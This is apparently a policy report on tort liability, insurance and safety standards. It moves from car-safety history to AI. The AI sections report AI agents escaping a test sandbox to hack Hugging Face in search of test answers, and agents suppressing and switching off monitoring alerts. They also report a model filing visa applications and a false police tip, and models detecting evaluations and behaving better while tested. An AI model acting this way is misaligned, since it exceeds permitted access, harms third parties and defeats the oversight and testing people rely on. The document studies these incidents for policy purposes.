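The long-run trend does not settle the dispute. Viscusi reports that deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 21.65 in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008. The rate was about 5.5 in 1966, so it fell by roughly 3 percent a year both before and after the federal law. This fits Peltzman's view that other causes would have kept reducing deaths anyway. But the rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s, and it might not have started falling again without new equipment.

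*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a government study, estimated that technologies linked to federal standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, a much larger effect than any estimate in the early debate. The total includes 27,621 lives saved in 2012, when about 34,000 people died on the roads. Seat belts account for more than half of the total.

Kahane estimated how much each feature improves the chance of surviving or avoiding a crash, often by comparing otherwise similar cars with and without it. For a feature like the seat belt, this measures how well it protects people in a crash, but would not count any extra crashes caused by bolder driving. The total also includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before a rule required it, so it overstates what regulation achieved. Even if offsetting behaviour cancelled out a quarter of the lives saved, the equipment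 would still have saved about 460,000 people.

Requiring equipment was also not enough, because people didn't always use it. All new cars had seat belts by 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven people wore them. Most of the lives saved by seat belts were saved after 1984, when states began requiring people to wear them. For years, the failure to wear seat belts was a bigger problem than offsetting behaviour, which usually refers to people taking new risks.

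### Crash tests run by insurers

Federal standards set a minimum but give manufacturers little reason to exceed it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, gave them a reason by publishing ratings that buyers could compare. In 1995 it began crashing new cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that struck only part of the front. This test was harder than the government's full-width crash because less of the car's structure absorbed the impact. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers redesigned them until nearly all earned the top rating.

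The Institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in this test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Careful drivers may be more likely to choose highly rated cars, so the design may not explain the whole difference. But most manufacturers redesigned their cars even though no law required them to pass the test, which is good evidence that the ratings influenced them.

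Car insurers share the cost of the tests, so they also avoid the problem that discouraged early fire insurers from paying for prevention on their own.

### When voluntary standards were enough

Hair dryers are the best example of a voluntary standard that worked. Large retailers already expected electrical goods to carry the Underwriters Laboratories mark, so a manufacturer that ignored the standard would have struggled to sell its dryers. The shock protection was cheap, did not make the dryer less convenient, and required no effort from the user. In 2011, the CPSC declared dryers without it a substantial hazard, which made them easier to stop at the border. By then the voluntary standard had produced most of the benefit, and the federal rule dealt mainly with importers who did not follow it.

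Child-resistant lighters and medicine bottles were less likely to spread voluntarily, because they are more annoying to use and many of the adults who buy them have no young children. If only one company had adopted the safer design, it would have had higher costs and a less convenient product than its competitors. BIC had a design ready by 1990, but a mandatory rule put the same burden on every manufacturer.

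A voluntary approach also needs a precise standard. In 2008, the epidemiologist Daniel Budnitz persuaded drug companies and regulators to work on flow restrictors, small valves that slow the liquid leaving a medicine bottle. They cost pennies and could have prevented many of the roughly 10,000 emergency-room visits a year involving children and liquid medicines, according to Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used*. But the companies had not agreed on a standard, so some bottles got weaker designs and others got none.

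The threat of regulation helped even where the standard stayed voluntary. Baby walkers had a voluntary standard for eleven years before the industry added a requirement to address falls down stairs, and it did so only after the CPSC had begun to write its own rule. The law that tells the CPSC to defer to voluntary standards therefore works best when companies believe the agency would regulate if they did nothing. An agency without the staff or the quorum to write rules would have trouble making that threat.

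Carmakers made a similar bargain over automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to react. In 2016, twenty manufacturers promised the government and the insurers' institute that they would fit it to almost all new cars by 2022. As a result, cars got basic systems years earlier than they would have under a rule. But the promise allowed systems that worked only at low speeds and couldn't detect pedestrians. In 2024 the government issued a mandatory standard that required braking at higher speeds and pedestrian detection.

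## Would lawsuits and insurers make AI systems safer?

Lawsuits and insurance have reduced accidents most reliably where people could tell what had caused the harm, the responsible company could pay for it, losses were frequent enough for insurers to price, and someone knew how to prevent them. Driverless car crashes meet all four conditions. Injuries linked to chatbots, and break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), meet some. A catastrophe that costs more than any company owns might meet none.

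Liability will probably do more to make everyday AI products safer than to reduce the largest dangers from AI. Insurers could in principle help reduce those dangers, but so far they have mostly avoided covering them.

| Harm | Can victims trace the cause? | Can the developer pay? | Can insurers price it? | Are there known precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Usually, from sensor records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
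| Chatbot injuries | Sometimes, from transcripts | Large developers can, start-ups may not | Not well yet | Some |
| Break-ins by agents | Yes, if someone detects and reports them | So far | Not well yet | Some, such as isolating tests from the internet |
| Catastrophes | Perhaps not | No | Very roughly | Few that anyone has proved |

### Driverless cars

A car crash happens at a known place and time, and a driverless car's sensors record it. Insurers also have decades of data on human drivers for comparison. In 2024, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo, Google's sister company that runs driverless cars, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo faced 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, while human drivers in the same areas would have faced about 78 and 26 over that distance.

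Waymo had an interest in the result, and the comparison covered too few miles to show much about deaths. At the recent American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 0.3 deaths over the same distance. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles.

Waymo develops the driving software and operates the taxis, so it pays for the crashes it causes and keeps the savings from preventing them. Large employers that paid their own accident claims had a similar incentive in the 1920s. But Waymo also has to be careful to keep its permits and passengers, so its safety record does not show how much of its caution comes from the threat of lawsuits.

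Regulators acted faster than any court when Waymo's rival Cruise had a serious accident. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco, and the taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, giving as one reason that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

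Liability could also delay safer cars. Suppose human drivers injure ten people and, because many drivers have little insurance, pay each victim an average of $30,000. Driverless cars covering the same distance injure one person, who wins $1 million from a rich company. The driverless cars prevent nine injuries but cost more than three times as much in damages. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) proposes easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars, while tightening them for AI agents. Easing the rules makes sense only if someone keeps tracking crashes, because a software update could make a whole fleet more dangerous overnight.

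### Injuries linked to chatbots

Product liability developed around physical goods, so a developer can argue that its chatbot is a service, or that its words are protected speech. Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son tested these arguments. The company's chatbots often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed because the app could count as a product and the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

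Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Other cases may reach a verdict. Seven families sued in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis or encouraged suicide (AI Frontiers, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, 2026). In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

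Causation is the hardest part of these cases. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 100 million typical chatbot users, about 14,000 would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Insurers would find it hard to set a premium without knowing how many of those deaths courts would blame on the developer. But a chatbot company usually has a written record of what its product told the victim, and families suing over cigarette fires or exploding bottles seldom had such good evidence.

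AI companies also know of some precautions they can take. After the lawsuits, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. The timing suggests that liability contributed to these changes, though senators were also investigating the company. Nobody has measured how many injuries the changes prevented, and the same is true of the safety improvements that manufacturers reported in the 1980s.

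### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's later complaint. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

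Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke in, and the company can pay for the damage. The legal difficulty is that an AI system, not an employee, decided to do it. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open question. California has settled part of this question with a rule, in force since January 2026, that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

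Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September for breaking California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The suit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI says that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards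 and published detailed reports.

The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users that way, the penalty would be $5 billion. A company cannot easily adjust its precautions when the penalty is so uncertain.

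The break-in also shows a limit of ordinary damages. They are based on the harm done, which seems to have been small, and not on what 700 agents could have done to a hospital or a power company. That may be why both lawsuits ask for court orders. A judge who granted one would be doing much the same work as a safety regulator, but for a single company and after the break-in.

Many victims may never learn that they have a claim. Of the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill out American visa applications and sent police a false murder tip. Anthropic had found the incidents only recently, while searching old logs, and the governments involved heard about them months after they happened. Google has also disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May, according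 to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. A developer that expects few of its victims to find out has less reason to prevent the harm. Mandatory reporting is therefore useful to courts as well as regulators.

OpenAI announced tighter isolation and monitoring of its tests in August, before either suit was filed. The suits therefore did not cause those changes, though the prospect of being sued might have.

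### Proposals to change the law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

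The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. This could help European families bring chatbot cases. But it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another basis for its claim. It doesn't cover property or data that individuals use only for work, and it exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

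The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume that a company's failure to follow safety rules caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake, and civil society groups asked for new liability rules, but Parliament declined to challenge the decision (Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

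In the United States, members of Congress and campaigners have proposed several laws, none of which Congress has passed:

| Proposal | Form | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Creates a federal right to sue AI developers as if they were manufacturers |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill, October 2026 | Makes developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents |
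| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Model bill, July 2026 | Makes developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Model state bill, July 2026 | Treats the most powerful models as products |

The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about safety, and products that were unreasonably dangerous when released. State and federal attorneys general could sue too. A company that deploys someone else's AI system could be liable if it misused or modified the system, but it could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer was bankrupt, victims might therefore still be able to sue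 the deployer. The bill would also help past victims by covering harm that happened before it passed, though it could prevent only future injuries.

Some of the bill's terms are vague. A victim could win by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not specifically define this phrase. Courts would have to work out what it means case by case, and until then developers would not know which precautions were enough.

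Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on people who may have no relationship with the developer. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could matter more to victims of a break-in than ordinary product liability, because they cannot protect themselves by choosing a different product. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals only with hacking, but its criminal penalties could deter managers whose company's insurer or shareholders would otherwise bear the cost (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

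Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty that replaced stronger state rules could leave some victims worse off.

### Should developers pay regardless of fault?

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) has the most ambitious proposal. The nonprofit wants developers to be strictly liable when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Its bill would cover general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Ordinary users, universities and companies that build on the models would be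 exempt. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers.

The Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about training and safety decisions is inside the developer's laboratory. It also compares frontier AI to explosives, which are dangerous even when handled carefully. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly argues that courts should treat powerful systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous.

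The theory of accident law also supports strict liability. Courts would not have to decide how much testing was reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and developers would have to account for the risk that remains after testing when deciding whether to release a model.

The effect on open models is a serious objection. Under the Institute's bill, a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later uses and modified versions. It could not monitor those uses or withdraw the model. Some developers would probably stop publishing weights. That would be reasonable if the models' dangers outweighed their benefits, but a company that gives a model away keeps only a small part of the benefits and would bear all of this liability. It might withhold models that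 do more good than harm.

Kahn (2026) adds in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer must pay for whatever a law firm or hospital does with its model, it may prefer to sell legal or medical services itself to control the risk.

Juries are another source of uncertainty. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed one person while the company's driver-assistance system was on. The jury put only a third of the blame on Tesla, but $200 million of the award was punitive. Under strict liability, juries would not have to judge how careful a developer had been, but they would still have to decide what caused the harm, how much compensation to award and, if the law allowed, whether to punish the company.

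### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. It would be easy to describe this as a company that lawsuits destroyed, but its finances suggest otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, gives these figures:

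| | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company spent far more on computing alone than it ever earned. It blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy and frightened off investors, but the business was losing money even without them.

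The case is better evidence that a start-up may be unable to pay its victims. Character.AI reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and more than $50 million in debts according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. One verdict as large as Tesla's would exceed its total assets. Any remaining victims may have to share what is left with landlords, suppliers and other creditors.

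A bankrupt company's product may also stay in use without the company's liabilities, because a buyer in bankruptcy can often take the assets free of earlier claims. Character.AI planned to auction its models and data on December 1, and Disney had offered $20 million for some of its intellectual property. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data behind its models.

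### Harms larger than any company

Even the richest developer could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. Studies of wages and car prices suggest valuing a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, a system that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and no company has assets on that scale. The strict liability proposed by the Future of Life Institute would start at 100 deaths, or about $1 billion of harm, so it would work best for disasters above that threshold that the developer could still pay for.

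The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of greater harm while they still can. Suppose a break-in does $10 million of harm, and the evidence suggests that the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A court would then award as much as $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $10 million.

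This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts would disagree by factors of a hundred or more. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they would be 100 times the compensation. Legislators might be able to authorise larger awards, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

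### What happened with cyber insurance

Compulsory insurance is another way to make a developer pay before a disaster. Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where companies have too little reason to be careful. They can therefore add more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders than for product failures, which customers can punish themselves. AI companies have less reason to be careful because they are racing for customers, much of the benefit from their safety research goes to competitors, and they share the reputational damage from one another's accidents. Young companies also tend to ignore rare disasters.

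It is less clear whether insurers would correct these problems. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. That market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when their data was stolen, which led to lawsuits. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts for them.

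This mostly did not happen. Many companies kept attacks secret, and hackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Most insurers asked customers to fill in long questionnaires instead of testing their systems, and based premiums largely on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security usually paid the same as before.

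Insurers also had reason to avoid learning too much about an attack, because a detailed report could help the victims sue the policyholder. Trout, who is more optimistic overall, acknowledges that lawyers hired by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. Withholding the findings lowers the insurer's costs but makes another attack more likely.

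Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and many insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Like the sprinklers that fire insurers supported, this precaution is well understood and fairly easy to check. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and says it never developed a proper way to verify what customers were doing.

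Trout argues that even crude premiums could help because they rise as a company deploys more AI, which discourages reckless expansion. But like the German accident associations' charges, such a premium would charge a company for its size and give it hardly any reason to make its models safer.

Trout also overstates insurers' role by crediting their inspectors and engineers with halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Aldrich's estimate gives the same figure, but it measures the effect of safety technology and practices from every source, and many of the large companies that led the safety movement paid their own claims.

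Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence on what insurers do by default. Trout largely agrees with them, and thinks lawmakers would have to intervene before insurers made AI much safer. They still disagree about whether this could work, or whether governments should concentrate on regulating developers directly.

### Insurers that refuse AI risks, and some that want them

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CSIS cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk, and met five others only with difficulty. The worst problem is that an insurer cannot see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether it has safety controls in place.

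When an insurer excludes a risk, the company bears the loss itself, which can make it more careful. But an exclusion has little effect on a company that could not pay anyway, and it removes the insurer's financial reason to check the company's work. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face, let alone for a catastrophe.

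A few start-ups combine AI insurance with inspection, much as Hartford Steam Boiler did for boilers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has written a standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against it. Armilla tests customers' AI systems before offering cover. This may help a business that wants to know whether an AI customer-service agent is reliable.

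But Hartford's inspectors knew what a corroded boiler plate looked like and what would happen if nobody replaced it. An auditor can attack an AI system with thousands of test prompts, which is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant, but passing them does not prove that the system will behave well in a new situation. The policies also may not cover the worst risks. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Fire insurers had the same problem when they covered many buildings on one city block.

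### Nuclear insurance as a model

Nuclear power companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability and promised government money on top of the private insurance. It later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the industry:

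1. Each nuclear plant's operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor.
3. Together, these layers provide roughly $16 billion. Companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

For a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The system has had one major American test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the other reactor owners did not have to contribute.

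Trout thinks AI developers should form a mutual, an insurer they would own together, to cover catastrophes. If they did not, the government could require them to buy cover from a joint pool. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their disasters. Trout would also stop a developer from relying entirely on an insurer that it alone owns, as some large technology companies do. A company that pays its own claims has a good incentive to prevent losses it can afford, but owning its insurer adds no incentive to prevent a loss that would bankrupt both.

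Insurers' experience with nuclear power shows that they can price a risk without much data. In the 1970s, they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operated, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right, though that judgment is based on very few serious accidents.

It is harder to show that insurance made reactors safe. Insurers inspected plants and rated their safety, but federal inspectors also work at every plant, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own organisation to inspect and rate operators. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90 percent, but no study cited by either side separates the insurers' effect from the regulator's.

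A pool of AI companies would also have fewer members. The owners of about 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If five developers each promised $10 billion after a disaster, the pool would hold $50 billion. That would cover a cyberattack like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion worldwide in 2017. It would not cover a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, for which Trout cites an estimated American cost of $16 trillion, more than 300 times the size of the pool. A disaster might also destroy investors' confidence in every developer just when each had to find its $10 billion.

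Catastrophe bonds would avoid that last problem because investors put up the money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers suggests using them for risks that ordinary insurers cannot carry, and predicts that they would push developers towards tougher safety standards. They would do so only if investors could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one and charged them different rates.

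A cap on liability lets a developer ignore any harm above the limit, even if the developer could pay for some of it. Congress accepted this drawback for nuclear power because it wanted companies to build reactors. AI companies are already building their systems without a cap, so lawmakers have less reason to offer one unless they get something in return, such as compulsory insurance and access for independent inspectors.

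## Would standards and inspectors make AI systems safer?

After 1852, a steamboat inspector could measure the pressure in a boiler, safely test whether it would burst, and tell the owner what to repair. The engineers who wrote the national boiler code of 1915 could also draw on decades of inspections. AI inspectors have much less to work with. They can check how a company isolates, monitors and secures its models, but no test yet reliably shows how a model will behave once people use it.

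The law is at an early stage too. The European Union could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026. California and New York rely mainly on what developers report about themselves, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements.

### Can inspectors test a model like a boiler?

An inspector needs something to measure. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The amount of computing is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to danger, as a boiler's size would be. A model's abilities matter more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Writing such long tasks is expensive,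 and so is paying people to attempt them for comparison.

A good test also has to predict how a system behaves in use. This may be harder for AI models than for boilers, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 Astra model, released in November 2026, described more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that newer versions of Anthropic's Claude behaved better in a replayed test, but their output also identified it as a test more often.

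Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of real tasks, but detects nine out of ten tests and behaves safely in those. The measured failure rate will be 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the inspector more confident in that figure without making it more accurate.

In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had exposed the gap by measuring emissions as the cars were driven. An AI model might also learn to behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it.

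Monitoring models while they work is the equivalent of a road test, but models can interfere with that too. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as reported by Boone, the company found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Even a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested would be hard to certify, because serious failures may be rare. If the model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, inspectors can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. If it then handles a million requests a day, it could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them.

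### Known fixes and the time to write them down

The most successful workplace rules required specific fixes, such as automatic couplers, for common dangers. AI developers have a few fixes of this kind, such as the tighter isolation and monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector could check these without knowing how the model reasons. But nobody has a comparable fix that makes a model reliably follow instructions.

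This suggests inspecting laboratories before trying to certify models. Many of the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so better containment could have prevented them whatever the models were inclined to do. However, OpenAI said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

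Safety codes also need time to mature. In the nineteenth century, typical boiler pressures rose less than threefold over about forty years. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year. If a committee spent three years writing a standard for testing such models, the models it was written for would probably be obsolete by the time it was published.

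### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies heavily on technical standards. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used as safety components in products, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows an officially published "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the law's requirements.

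The standards are well behind schedule, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Meanwhile, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. They gave the missing standards as one reason.

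The standard that has appeared covers quality management, which is how a company organises its work. Good procedures can prevent accidents, as company safety departments did in the 1920s. But an inspector learns little about whether an AI system is dangerous by checking that the company's paperwork is in order.

In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters because private bodies write these standards, which will largely determine what the law requires in practice.

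There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead. Following the code is a practical way to comply, but it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### What gives a standard force

Boiler and fire codes gained force from insurers, city ordinances and state laws. Most AI standards have weaker backing:

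| Scheme | What it examines | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standards | High-risk AI systems | A legal presumption of compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models | The Commission's acceptance of it as a way to comply |
| ISO 42001 and the NIST framework | How a company manages AI risks | Customers, and the developer's own promises |
| US and UK government testing | What a model can do | Agreements with developers |
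| Licensed private auditors | Whatever the government specifies | Nothing yet; a law would have to create them |

ISO 42001 is an international standard that private auditors can certify a company against. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a similar framework that has no certification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that both inform OpenAI's approach to safety, a statement that commits the company to very little.

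State law can turn such a promise into a duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use national and international standards, and then to comply with it. A developer that promises to follow a demanding standard is therefore bound by it. This could reward vague commitments, because a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Under the boiler code, by contrast, every manufacturer selling in a state that adopted it had to meet the same rules.

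Insurance could push AI companies to get private certification, as some start-ups hope, or a licensing law could require it. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals, license private regulators to pursue them, and require AI companies to hire one of those regulators. Competing regulators might develop better tests than a government could and change them faster. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, included a version of this idea, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

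Companies may pick lenient auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. A licensing scheme for AI auditors would need similar protections, and even honest auditors would need reliable tests of whether an AI system is safe.

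### Government testers without the power to say no

The main American body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. A day later, OpenAI proposed a federal system in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, with CAISI as the country's main institution for frontier safety. The proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their release but would not let it approve or block them, according to longform.social.

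Supporters see that limit as an advantage. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing regime is to have a civilian agency do it, mostly without classified material (thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A tester that can't block a release can still influence a developer by publishing its findings. Insurers' crash-test ratings changed car design this way. But drivers chose safer cars partly to protect themselves, while the people most at risk from an AI cyberattack may not be the developer's customers.

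In late September 2026, AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an agreement at the White House to set voluntary standards. Congress has not yet passed a law on AI safety. OpenAI has since argued that AI systems that speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments", and has called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

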